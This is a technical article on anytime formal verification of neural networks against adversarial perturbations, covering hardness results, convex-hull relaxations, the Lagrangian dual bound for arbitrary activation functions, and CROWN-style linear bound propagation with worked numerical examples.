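# Anytime formal verification of neural networks against adversarial perturbations: the trade-off between scope and tightness

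## What a robustness verifier has to prove

Formal verification of neural networks is the search for mathematical proofs about how a trained network behaves. A verifier is a program that looks for these proofs. It has to settle a claim about every input in a set that is nearly always infinite, whereas a test runs the network on a finite list of inputs. Much of the research concerns robustness, the requirement that a classifier give the same answer when someone changes its input a little.

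One family of verifiers computes an upper bound on how badly the network can break the property, then lowers that bound step by step. These verifiers are called "anytime" because the user can stop them at any time and still have a valid bound. They work on almost any kind of network and many kinds of property. However, their bounds are often too loose to prove properties that are true, and for some of those properties extra running time does not help.

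The networks are mostly feed-forward. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases), and applies an activation function to each component of the result. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixel values, the last layer produces one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the prediction.

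### Why a failed attack proves so little

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes the network give a wrong answer. Attack algorithms search for such changes, typically by starting from the original input and nudging it in whatever direction raises the score of a wrong label, without leaving the allowed range.

A successful attack proves that a network is not robust, since anyone can run the network on the input that the attack found, but a failed attack does not prove robustness. The search is a hard optimisation problem, and Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* that the perturbation an algorithm finds may be far from the worst one. They cite earlier work in which weak attacks made networks look more robust than they were. Running more attacks of the same kind does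 not prove robustness either. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* that an attack handles a single input at a time and so can never exhaust the search space. A guarantee needs an upper bound on the worst case, and an attack gives only a lower bound.

### Verification as a maximisation problem

A property must be stated mathematically before it can be proved, and much of what people want from a classifier can't realistically be stated that way. For example, Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that a formula for identifying pictures of dogs would be extremely hard to write, and that anyone who had one would probably not need the network. Robustness avoids this difficulty because it only compares the network's answers with one another.

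A specification has two parts, a set S of allowed inputs and a condition that every output must meet. Write f(x) for the vector of outputs on input x. Dvijotham and colleagues take conditions of the form c·f(x) + d ≤ 0, where c is a vector of coefficients and d is a number. Verification then turns on one quantity:

p* = maximum of c·f(x) + d over all x in S

The maximum violation, p*, is the largest amount by which any allowed input breaks the condition. The property holds exactly when p* ≤ 0. If the condition consists of several linear inequalities, the verifier treats each as a separate problem.

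The model case is an image x⁰ with correct label i, where an adversary may change each pixel by at most ε. The set S is then a box containing every x with |x_k − x⁰_k| ≤ ε for each pixel k. To rule out a switch to some wrong label j, set c_j = 1, c_i = −1, every other coefficient to 0, and d = 0. Now c·f(x) is the score of j minus the score of i, and if its maximum is at or below zero, no allowed perturbation lifts j above i. With ten labels there are nine of these problems, and the verifier has to prove all nine. (Many papers state the same thing the other way up, as a minimum lead that the correct label must keep. Multiplying by −1 converts one form into the other.)

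Without activation functions, this would be easy. The score difference would be a linear function w·x + b, and the worst perturbation would raise each pixel with a positive weight by ε and lower each pixel with a negative weight by ε. The maximum would therefore be w·x⁰ + b + ε·Σ|w_k|. This formula fails for networks with activation functions, because the worst direction for one pixel depends on which ReLUs pass their input through, and that depends on all the other pixels.

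### Three answers, and what they are worth

A verifier returns "proved" if it shows that p* ≤ 0, or a counterexample if it finds an allowed input x with c·f(x) + d > 0. It returns "unknown" if it runs out of time, or if its upper bound on p* stays above zero and it finds no counterexample. An "unknown" result doesn't establish whether the property is true or false.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes how the field's annual competition scored these answers. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earned nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers checked counterexamples by running the network on them. If two tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to prove it.

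The heavy penalty protects soundness. A verifier is sound if it never returns "proved" for a false property. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the property or finds a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown" about a true property however long it runs. The anytime methods are sound and incomplete.

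### Why exact answers are expensive

One reason to accept an incomplete verifier is that exact verification is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give polynomial-time algorithms for a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) illustrates the hardness with a small network built from a graph. The network has one hidden layer and takes an input x_i between 0 and 1 for each vertex i. Its output is the sum, over all edges between vertices i and j, of ReLU(x_i − x_j) + ReLU(x_j − x_i), which equals |x_i − x_j|. The output is convex in each input separately, so moving an input to whichever of 0 or 1 gives the larger output never lowers it, and some maximum has every input at 0 or 1. At such a maximum, the output is the number of edges that join a 0 to a 1. Maximising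 the output therefore solves Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

Guy Katz and colleagues published a proof of NP-completeness for ReLU networks in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange repaired flaws in it in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). Their argument also shows why the problem is hard. Once each ReLU's input is fixed as positive or negative, the network is linear on that region and a linear program handles it quickly, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ such patterns. The NP-complete task is finding a counterexample, which is short and easy to check. Proving that none exists is co-NP-complete, according to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026), and no comparably short certificate is known for that.

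Verification remains hard in the worst case even for restricted networks. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that it stays NP-complete for ReLU networks only four neurons wide. Smooth activation functions do not remove the difficulty either, since Dvijotham and colleagues show that verification is NP-hard for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard.

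All of this concerns the worst case, but the hardness does not depend on weights that line up exactly. Soltanalian proves that, under a standard complexity assumption, no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time on every network of this kind, even after a little random noise is added to the weights. The theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and complete verifiers do settle many practical instances.

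### Relaxations and a small example

An incomplete verifier replaces the exact problem by a relaxation, an easier problem that allows everything the network can do and more. Its maximum can only be too high, so it bounds p* from above. A small network shows how much too high. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each in [−1, 1], and the output

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

The true maximum is 2. If both ReLUs are active, y = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one is active, y is x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, which is also at most 2. The input (1, 0) gives y = 2.

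The crudest relaxation is interval arithmetic, which tracks only a lower and an upper limit for each number in the network. To get the upper limit of a neuron's input, the verifier multiplies each positive weight by the upper limit of the value it acts on and each negative weight by the lower limit, then adds the products and the bias. Swapping upper and lower gives the lower limit. These two limits are the neuron's pre-activation bounds. Applying an increasing activation function to them gives the limits on the neuron's output, and the next layer repeats the procedure. In the example, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie in [−2, 2], so each ReLU outputs something in [0, 2], and the computed upper limit on y is 4. But y can reach 4 only if x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both equal 2, which requires x1 = 2, outside the input range. Interval arithmetic misses this because it ignores that the two neurons share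 their inputs.

A better relaxation replaces each ReLU by its convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains its graph between the pre-activation bounds. For an input z between l < 0 and u > 0, the hull is a triangle, and the output h may be any number with

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper edge of each triangle is h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the bounds for the two neurons gives y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2, so y is at most 3. The x2 terms cancel because the hulls preserve each neuron's dependence on the shared inputs. The bound is loose because the triangles include points above the ReLU graph. At (1, 0), each ReLU outputs 1, but its triangle allows 1.5.

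### What running time can and cannot remove

An anytime bound is one that is valid whenever the computation stops and that further computation can improve. In the methods at issue, the computation adjusts a set of numbers attached to the neurons, called dual variables, and every setting of them yields a valid bound. Let U_t be the bound at time t, U* the best bound that the relaxation can give, and p* the true maximum violation. Then

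U_t − p* = (U_t − U*) + (U* − p*).

The term U_t − U* is the optimisation gap, which more running time can close. The term U* − p* is the relaxation gap, which would remain even if the computer found the relaxation's optimum exactly. In the small network, a computation that starts at the interval value of 4 has an optimisation gap of 1 and a relaxation gap of 1, so more running time can lower the bound to 3 but no further.

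Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, prove that this limit applies to a large class of verifiers, however each computes its bound. Any relaxation solvable in polynomial time must leave a gap on some networks, since one that was exact on every network would solve an NP-hard problem. The gap can be large. In the Max-Cut network, the hulls allow exactly 1 per edge for any graph, so for 100 vertices with an edge between every pair, the bound is 4,950, while the true maximum is 2,500.

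Rewriting the network cannot always make the hull bounds exact. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that even for the maximum of two numbers, no finite ReLU network that computes the function has exact hull bounds on every box.

A method's scope is the range of activation functions, architectures, input sets and output conditions it can handle. Its tightness is how close its proven bound lies to p*. The method of Dvijotham and colleagues has very wide scope, since it takes any feed-forward architecture and any activation function and can even handle discrete inputs. On ReLU networks, though, its best bound is the one the hulls give.

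What a given amount of looseness costs depends on the property. Here are three claims about y, each in the form y − a ≤ 0, so that every entry is a violation:

| Property | True maximum p* | Best hull bound U* | Interval bound | Answer from the hull bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 3.2 | −1.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | proved |
| y ≤ 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | unknown |
| y ≤ 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | unknown |

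The interval bound is too loose to prove y ≤ 3.2, but more running time can help. As the computation lowers the bound, the violation falls from 0.8 towards −0.2. The verifier can stop as soon as the violation reaches zero, before the optimisation gap has fully closed.

The claim y ≤ 2.5 is also true, by half a unit, but the hulls can never prove it because the bound settles at 0.5. A proof needs either a tighter relaxation or a split into cases, for instance by the sign of x1 + x2.

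The claim y ≤ 1.8 is false, and its bound also settles above zero. A positive bound therefore doesn't show whether a property is true or false. An attack can disprove this claim just by finding x = (1, 0), where y = 2.

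## The dual bound for arbitrary activation functions

To lower a bound step by step, a verifier needs a formula that gives a valid bound for every setting of its dual variables. Dvijotham and colleagues derived one by Lagrangian relaxation, a standard optimisation technique that replaces each equation that makes a problem hard with a term in the objective, proportional to how far the equation is from holding. With the layer equations replaced in this way, the verifier can treat each neuron separately, and almost any activation function is easy to handle for a single neuron.

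### From layer equations to a bound

Suppose the network has K hidden layers, and write a_0 for the input x. Hidden layer k computes

z_k = W_k a_{k−1} + b_k and a_k = h(z_k),

with weights W_k, biases b_k and activation function h. The output layer is linear, so the violation c·f(x) + d is a linear function of a_K, which can be written as q·a_K + r. The small network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), has K = 1 and q = (1, 1).

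Pre-activation bounds, for instance from interval arithmetic, confine each component of z_k to an interval [l, u], which also bounds a_k.

Now attach a vector of dual variables μ_k to each weight equation and a vector λ_k to each activation equation, and form

L = q·h(z_K) + r + Σ_k μ_k·(z_k − W_k a_{k−1} − b_k) + Σ_{k<K} λ_k·(a_k − h(z_k)).

The last activation equation needs no dual variables, because L already uses h(z_K) in place of a_K. Let D(μ, λ) be the maximum of L over every a_0 in S and every z_k and a_k within their limits. This maximisation ignores the layer equations, so the maximum may occur at a z_1 that no input produces. The dual variables set how much such a mismatch adds to L or subtracts from it, and with well-chosen values, mismatches can raise the maximum only slightly.

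Every setting of μ and λ gives a valid bound, a property called weak duality. Running the network on any allowed input x gives values of z_k and a_k that lie within their limits, so they are among the candidates for the maximum. They also satisfy every layer equation, so every bracket in L is zero and L equals the violation at x. The maximum of L is therefore at least as large as the violation at x. Since this holds for every allowed x, D(μ, λ) ≥ p*.

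The argument holds for any h, as long as the pre-activation bounds are correct and the verifier never underestimates the maximum of L.

The function D is also convex. For any fixed choice of the a's and z's, L is a linear function of μ and λ plus a constant, and the maximum of such functions is convex. Every local minimum of D is therefore global. A verifier can search for the minimum with a subgradient method, a version of gradient descent for functions with kinks, and can stop after any step with a valid bound. Dvijotham and colleagues prove both validity and convexity in their first theorem.

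### Splitting the maximum by layer and neuron

D would be useless if its maximum were as hard to compute as p*. But without the layer equations, no term of L ties one neuron's z to another's, so the verifier can maximise over each variable separately. Collecting the terms gives D as a sum of four parts:

- a constant, r − Σ_k μ_k·b_k
- an input term, the maximum of −(W_1ᵀμ_1)·a_0 over all a_0 in S
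- a linking term for each hidden layer k < K, the maximum of (λ_k − W_{k+1}ᵀμ_{k+1})·a_k over the limits on a_k
- a neuron term for each hidden neuron, the maximum of μz − λh(z) over z in [l, u], where μ and λ are that neuron's own dual variables

In the last hidden layer, λ_K stands for −q, which is not adjustable.

The input term is linear, and it is the only term that involves S. If each pixel of an image x⁰ may change by at most ε, the formula for linear functions from the previous section gives a maximum of −v·x⁰ + ε·Σ|v_i|, where v = W_1ᵀμ_1. If the adversary may instead move the whole image by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, the maximum is −v·x⁰ + ε·‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the Euclidean length of v. The bound also works for any other set S over which the verifier can quickly maximise a linear function.

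For the linking terms, the verifier uses the upper limit of each component of a_k that has a positive coefficient and the lower limit of each component that has a negative one.

Most of the computation in evaluating D is multiplying vectors by the transposed weight matrices. Backpropagation does the same multiplications to compute gradients during training, so ordinary deep learning software can evaluate D on graphics processors. The number of dual variables grows only linearly with the number of neurons.

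### The one-neuron problem

The activation function appears only in the neuron terms. Each of them asks for the maximum of

g(z) = μz − λh(z) over l ≤ z ≤ u.

This is a problem in one variable, however large the network is.

For a ReLU with l < 0 < u, the graph of g consists of two straight pieces that meet at z = 0. The maximum is at an end of a piece, so it equals

max(μl, 0, (μ − λ)u).

If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, g is a single straight line and the verifier only has to compare its values at l and u.

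The sigmoid function, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and has slope s(z)(1 − s(z)), which never exceeds 1/4. The maximum of g is either at l or u, or at a point between them where the slope of g is zero. At such a point, μ = λ·s(z)(1 − s(z)). Writing p for s(z) turns this into the quadratic equation p(1 − p) = μ/λ, with solutions

p = (1 ± √(1 − 4μ/λ))/2.

These are real and lie strictly between 0 and 1 only if 0 < μ/λ ≤ 1/4. Since p is an output of the sigmoid, the verifier still has to recover the input, z = log(p/(1 − p)). The two values of p add up to 1, so the two inputs differ only in sign:

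z = ± log((1 + √(1 − 4μ/λ)) / (1 − √(1 − 4μ/λ))).

The verifier evaluates g at l, at u, and at whichever of these two points lie in [l, u], and keeps the largest value.

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from −1 to 1 and has slope 1 − tanh²(z). Setting the slope of g to zero gives tanh(z) = ±√(1 − μ/λ), so for 0 < μ/λ ≤ 1 the extra points to check are

z = ± artanh(√(1 − μ/λ)),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh.

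The formulas in the appendix of Dvijotham and colleagues contain two misprints, either of which can make a verifier unsound. The final expression for the sigmoid leaves out the inverse and uses p itself as the input, and the expression for tanh lists the positive root twice. For example, let h be the sigmoid with μ = −0.1, λ = −1 and z in [−4, 4]. The true maximum of g is about 0.681, at z ≈ 2.06, but the misprinted formula gives about 0.620. If D is too low by that amount, it may fall below p*, and the verifier may then declare a false property proved. For tanh, g has its interior maximum at the missing negative root whenever λ is positive.

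### Why almost any activation function will do

An activation function without a neat formula is no obstacle, because the verifier only needs an upper limit on g over an interval. Evaluating g on a fine grid isn't enough. The true maximum may lie between two grid points, and the grid would then underestimate it. Dvijotham and colleagues give a safer method that cuts [l, u] into short pieces. On a piece from α to β, g is at most

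max(μα, μβ) + max(−λh(α), −λh(β)),

and the largest of these values over all the pieces is an upper limit on g. The formula is correct only if h is monotone on the piece, meaning that it never switches between rising and falling there. For h(z) = z² on the piece from −1 to 1, with μ = 0 and λ = 1, it gives −1, although the maximum of −z² is 0. Cutting the interval at z = 0, where the function turns, repairs this.

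The error from cutting loosens the bound but keeps it valid, and it is easy to control. On a monotone piece, the formula exceeds the true maximum by at most |μ|(β − α), because it maximizes the two parts of g separately, possibly at different points, and μz varies by at most that much over the piece. With μ = 0.5 and an interval from −2 to 2, 2,000 equal pieces keep the error within 0.001. The errors of all the neurons add up in D, so a large network needs finer pieces for the same overall accuracy.

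Some layers act on several components at once. Max-pooling, common in image networks, outputs the largest of a group of inputs, so the corresponding term of D is the maximum of Σ_j μ_j z_j − λ·max_j z_j over the whole group. The verifier treats each input z_i in turn as the largest and writes its value as t. Every other input z_j then ranges from its lower limit to the smaller of t and its own upper limit, and its best value is one of these two ends. This leaves a piecewise-linear problem in t, which the verifier solves for each i, keeping the largest result.

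The bound restricts the linear part of a layer even less. *Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (2018) lists convolutions, average pooling and batch normalisation with fixed parameters among the allowed operations, since each multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant vector. A skip connection adds one more linear term to an equation and leaves the one-neuron problems unchanged.

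### The small network, with ReLU and with tanh

The small network has a single hidden layer, so it has no adjustable λ, and its only dual variables are μ1 for the neuron with input x1 + x2 and μ2 for the neuron with input x1 − x2. The input term is the maximum of −(μ1 + μ2)x1 − (μ1 − μ2)x2 over x1 and x2 in [−1, 1], which is |μ1 + μ2| + |μ1 − μ2|. Swapping μ1 and μ2 leaves D unchanged, so by convexity replacing both with their average never raises D. We therefore only need to consider μ1 = μ2 = m.

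Each ReLU has l = −2, u = 2 and λ = −1, so its neuron term is max(−2m, 0, 2 + 2m), and the bound on y is

D(m) = 2·max(−2m, 0, 2 + 2m) + 2|m|.

If the two neurons use tanh instead, the output is tanh(x1 + x2) + tanh(x1 − x2). The neuron term becomes the maximum of mz + tanh(z) over z in [−2, 2], and the rest of the bound stays the same.

| m | Bound with ReLU | Bound with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.928 |
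| −0.25 | 3.5 | 1.574 |
| −0.42 | 3.16 | 1.523 |
| −0.5 | 3 | 1.533 |
| −1 | 6 | 4.072 |
| True maximum | 2 | 1.523 |

At m = 0, D is the interval bound. The same is true in any network when all the adjustable dual variables are zero, so a verifier that starts there and keeps its best result never does worse than interval arithmetic. At m = −1, the ReLU bound is looser than at m = 0 but still valid.

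The ReLU bound is lowest at m = −0.5, where it equals 3, the best bound that the convex hulls allow. Every m from −0.53 to −0.4 proves the claim y ≤ 3.2 from the previous section. Any such m serves as a certificate, because anyone can check the proof by evaluating D once at that m, without repeating the search that found it.

No setting brings the ReLU bound down to the true maximum of 2, which the network reaches at the input (1, 0), where both neurons receive z = 1. At m = −0.5, each neuron term has its maximum at z = −2 and z = 2, and is half as large at z = 1. With tanh and m ≈ −0.42, each neuron term has its maximum at z = 1, the value that the input (1, 0) produces. Every layer equation then holds at the maximum of L, so L equals the network's true output and the bound is exact.

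Bounds for tanh networks are not exact in general. In this example, z = 1 lies on a stretch where the tanh curve coincides with the upper edge of its convex hull, whereas the ReLU graph touches the upper edge of its triangle only at l and u.

### How low the bound can go

For one neuron, μz − λh(z) is a linear function of the point (z, h(z)), which lies on the graph of the activation function. A linear function has the same maximum over a set as over the set's convex hull, so D would not change if the verifier allowed every point in the graph's convex hull. D is therefore the dual of this relaxed problem as well as of the exact one.

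For ReLU networks, with S given by linear inequalities, the relaxed problem is a linear program, so by linear programming duality the lowest value of D equals the program's maximum. Ehlers (2017) had described this program a year earlier in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, using three inequalities to define each ReLU's triangle. Ehlers used it inside a complete verifier, where one solver picks which ReLUs are active and the linear program rules out combinations that can't occur. Dvijotham and colleagues prove in their second theorem that their dual has the same optimum as Ehlers's program.

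Salman and colleagues extended the equivalence between the dual and a convex relaxation from ReLU to sigmoid, tanh, step functions, polynomials and max-pooling over groups that don't overlap, among others. For all of these, the lowest value of D equals the best bound from a relaxation that replaces each activation function by its convex hull. The dual covers a wide range of activation functions, but for these it gives no tighter bound than the relaxation, even though it starts from the exact equations.

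This limit depends on the pre-activation bounds. Narrower intervals give smaller hulls and a lower optimum. True pre-activation bounds include every value the network can produce, so they leave p* unchanged and only tighten the relaxation. The dual method can also compute these bounds. Dvijotham and colleagues improve the bounds on a neuron by treating its value as the objective, lowering its dual bound for a while, and putting the result back into D. This requires solving an extra optimisation problem for each bound on each neuron.

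### The constrained dual of Wong and Kolter

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, had already derived a dual of the same linear program for ReLU networks. In their version, the dual variables must satisfy constraints to give a valid bound. For example, variables attached to inequalities can't be negative, and those of neighbouring layers have to balance.

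Wong and Kolter meet the constraints by computing the dual variables in one backward pass through the network. In the notation used above, the pass starts from λ_K = −q. For each neuron, it then sets

- μ = 0 if the ReLU is always inactive (u ≤ 0)
- μ = λ if the ReLU is always active (l ≥ 0)
- μ = λ·u/(u − l) if the ReLU may be either and λ is negative
- μ = αλ if the ReLU may be either and λ is positive, where α is any number from 0 to 1

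The pass moves to the previous layer by setting λ_{k−1} = W_kᵀμ_k. In the small network, λ = −1 and u/(u − l) = 1/2 for both neurons, so the pass gives μ = −0.5 and immediately reaches the best possible bound, 3.

Deeper networks usually contain neurons with positive λ, and the quality of the bound then depends on the α's. Wong and Kolter fix each α at u/(u − l), which is fast because it requires no search. A verifier could search over the α's instead, and every choice would still give a valid bound. However, the α's of successive layers multiply one another, so the bound is not a convex function of them. Instead of computing the bound in a single pass, Dvijotham and colleagues solve an unconstrained convex problem, and their dual isn't restricted to ReLU.

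Because the dual variables are unconstrained, a verifier can also use predicted values for them. A poor prediction loosens the bound but cannot make it false. In *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) trained a second neural network alongside the classifier to predict good dual variables for each image. This improved modestly on training with interval bounds. The share of test images without a proof of robustness fell from 5% to 4.44% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and from 72.21% to 70.79% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The allowed change per pixel was 0.1 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1.

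### A dual without λ

For any fixed μ and any layer k before the last hidden layer, the best λ_k in D is W_{k+1}ᵀμ_{k+1}, so a verifier can compute λ_k instead of searching for it. To show this for one neuron in layer k, let w be its component of W_{k+1}ᵀμ_{k+1}. The neuron contributes two maxima to D, one of μz − λh(z) over z and one of (λ − w)a over the limits on a. Since a = h(z) is always allowed, the two maxima add up to at least the maximum of μz − wh(z). Setting λ = w reaches this value because the second maximum is then zero.

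Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, derived this smaller dual differently. They gave each group of layer equations its own copy of the shared variables and attached dual variables to the constraint that the copies agree. They proved for ReLU networks that, with the same μ, their bound is never looser than the 2018 one. The two duals have the same optimum, so the newer one reduces only the optimisation gap.

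Bunel and colleagues compared the two duals on a small CIFAR-10 network, with the same average running time and the same kind of update steps, and the smaller dual gave consistently tighter bounds. They also used both duals in a branch-and-bound verifier with a limit of one hour per property. On the deepest of three networks, 9.6% of the properties timed out with the 2018 dual and 7.2% with the smaller one. When a commercial linear programming solver computed the bounds, 54% timed out, but that solver ran on one CPU core while the dual methods ran on a GPU.

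### The 2018 image experiments

Dvijotham and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their paper won the best paper award at the 2018 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. The paper's results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show where the dual was strong and weak at the time.

The experiments measured the adversarial error rate, the share of test images for which some perturbation of at most ε per pixel makes the classifier wrong. Counting every image that the verifier did not prove robust as an error gave an upper bound on this rate, and counting only the images on which an attack algorithm succeeded gave a lower bound. Each verification problem covered one image and one wrong label and had a time limit of 300 seconds.

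For the main comparison, Dvijotham and colleagues chose networks with smooth activation functions, sigmoid and tanh, because their method could do no better than the known linear program on ReLU networks. For perturbations of up to about 2 pixel units on the usual 0 to 255 scale, the two limits on the number of vulnerable images nearly met, which determined that number almost exactly. At larger radii the limits moved apart, and the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from loose bounds and how much from the attack missing vulnerable images.

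*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced the competing verifier, which works only for networks with one hidden layer. It relies on the fact that a perturbation of size ε changes a score difference by at most ε times the largest total slope in the allowed region. That slope depends on the slopes of the activation functions, and the method lets each of these take any value between 0 and 1. Finding the worst combination resembles the Max-Cut problem, so the method bounds the largest total slope with a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose unknown is a matrix. The program depends on the weights but not on the image, so one solution per pair of labels works for the whole test set.

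The dual gave much tighter bounds than the semidefinite program, which produced a useful result only on the smallest network, with 20 hidden neurons. A likely reason is that the semidefinite program allows each activation function its full range of slopes, however small ε is. The dual uses pre-activation bounds, which narrow as ε shrinks, so a smooth activation function is nearly linear on each interval. The comparison also disadvantaged the semidefinite method, since Raghunathan and colleagues designed it for networks trained to make its bound small.

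Other methods had much stronger results at larger radii on networks trained that way. Raghunathan and colleagues trained an MNIST network and proved that no perturbation of up to 0.1 per pixel (about 26 pixel units) could raise its error above 35%. Wong and Kolter proved a bound of 5.82% at the same radius for a convolutional network trained to make their dual bound small.

Much of this success came from the training. When Wong and Kolter applied their bound at the same radius to a network of the same design with ordinary training, it could not certify any test image. That network was fragile, since an attack succeeded on 81.68% of the images, but the bound also failed to certify the rest. Error rates from specially trained networks therefore do not show that one bound is tighter than another, and a fair comparison has to run both bounds on the same network.

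Dvijotham and colleagues also applied their method to networks trained on adversarial examples, with no term in the training objective to make verification easier. They obtained what they believed to be the first non-trivial verified bounds for CIFAR-10, though they described the classifier as rather poor. According to Gowal and colleagues, the classifier was a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons each. On such a network, the best bound the method can give is that of Ehlers's linear program.

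The semidefinite program performed poorly in 2018, but later that year *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced a different semidefinite relaxation that handles ReLU networks of any depth. It gave tighter bounds than earlier relaxations and meaningful guarantees on three networks that had not been trained with this relaxation in mind.

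## Linear bounds for tanh, GELU and other activation functions

The dual method searches over Lagrange multipliers for the network's equations. Bound propagation instead bounds each activation function with one straight line above it and one below, then passes these lines back through the layers to get a linear bound in terms of the input. The two methods give the same bound when their settings match. The lines make it easier to see where a bound is loose. Much of the work on newer activation functions such as GELU is about how to choose these lines.

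### Substituting backwards from the output

Suppose pre-activation bounds confine a neuron's input z to [l, u]. The verifier needs two lines that enclose the activation function h on this interval:

m_L·z + b_L ≤ h(z) ≤ m_U·z + b_U for every z in [l, u].

It starts with the violation, q·a_K + r, and works backwards:

1. Replace each component of a_K by a line in the matching component of z_K. Use the upper line if the coefficient is positive and the lower line if it is negative. The expression can only grow, so it remains an upper bound.
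2. Replace z_K by W_K a_{K−1} + b_K. This step is exact.
3. Do the same for each earlier layer, until only the input x is left and the bound has the form v·x + s.
4. Maximise v·x + s over the input set S.

For a box or a Euclidean ball, the last step uses the formulas from the previous section. If the perturbation is instead limited to a total change of ε across all pixels, the worst case puts the whole change on the pixel with the largest |v_k|, which adds ε·max|v_k|.

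The verifier computes pre-activation bounds with the same procedure. It treats a neuron's input as the network's output and runs the substitution twice, once for the upper bound and once for the lower. It has to start with the first hidden layer, because the lines that bound each layer's activation functions depend on that layer's pre-activation bounds. Every layer therefore needs its own backward pass, and the computation grows with the square of the depth.

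A slightly deeper network shows how these passes interact. Take y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs in [−1, 1], and feed it into one more ReLU:

o = ReLU(y − 1) − y/2.

Since y ranges from 0 to 2, the true maximum of o is 0. To enclose the new ReLU, the verifier needs bounds on y − 1. The upper lines on the first two neurons give y ≤ x1 + 2, as before, so y − 1 is at most 2, whereas interval arithmetic would give 3. The lower bound depends on how the verifier draws the lower lines.

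### CROWN

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) introduced the method as CROWN. Earlier methods of this kind worked only for ReLU, and Fast-Lin, which CROWN extends, also required the upper and lower lines to be parallel. CROWN accepts any pair of enclosing lines, so it works for any activation function for which such lines can be found.

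For a ReLU with l < 0 < u, the upper line is the top edge of the triangle, u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line can be αz for any α from 0 to 1. CROWN sets α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

Tanh, sigmoid and arctan all curve upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones, so one set of rules covers them:

- If l ≥ 0, the upper line is a tangent at any point of the interval, and the lower line joins the two ends of the curve.
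- If u ≤ 0, the upper line joins the ends and the lower line is a tangent.
- If the interval contains zero, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it at some point d ≥ 0. The lower line passes through the right end and touches the curve at some d ≤ 0. A binary search finds d. If the touching point would fall outside the interval, the line joins the two ends instead.

The main experiments measured the certified radius, the largest ε at which a method can prove an image robust. With each pixel allowed to change by at most ε, Zhang and colleagues used CROWN to certify radii 21% larger than Fast-Lin's on a four-layer MNIST network and 26% larger on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, each with 1,024 neurons per layer. Both methods ran on the same networks, so the gain comes from the choice of lines. CROWN also certified tanh and arctan networks with more than 10,000 neurons,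 taking about a minute per image on one processor core.

CROWN chooses its lines from l and u alone, computes one bound and stops, even if time remains. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) notes that the 2018 dual converges to tighter bounds than such one-pass methods.

### Tuning the slopes with α-CROWN

Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, so a verifier can search for the values that give the lowest final bound. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, did this by gradient descent, and the method became known as α-CROWN. After each step, it moves any α that has left the range back to 0 or 1. Deep learning software computes the gradients automatically on a graphics processor, which makes the search one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program. The user can stop it at any step and keep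 the best bound so far. (The formula in the paper has the outer minimum and maximum the wrong way round. Taken literally, it selects the loosest of the valid bounds.)

If the pre-activation bounds l and u stay fixed, the best slopes α give the same bound as Ehlers's linear program. But l and u also depend on the slopes in earlier layers, and α-CROWN can tune those slopes too. A linear program can't tune l and u, because making them variables would make the problem nonlinear. α-CROWN can therefore give a tighter bound than a linear program that uses untuned l and u.

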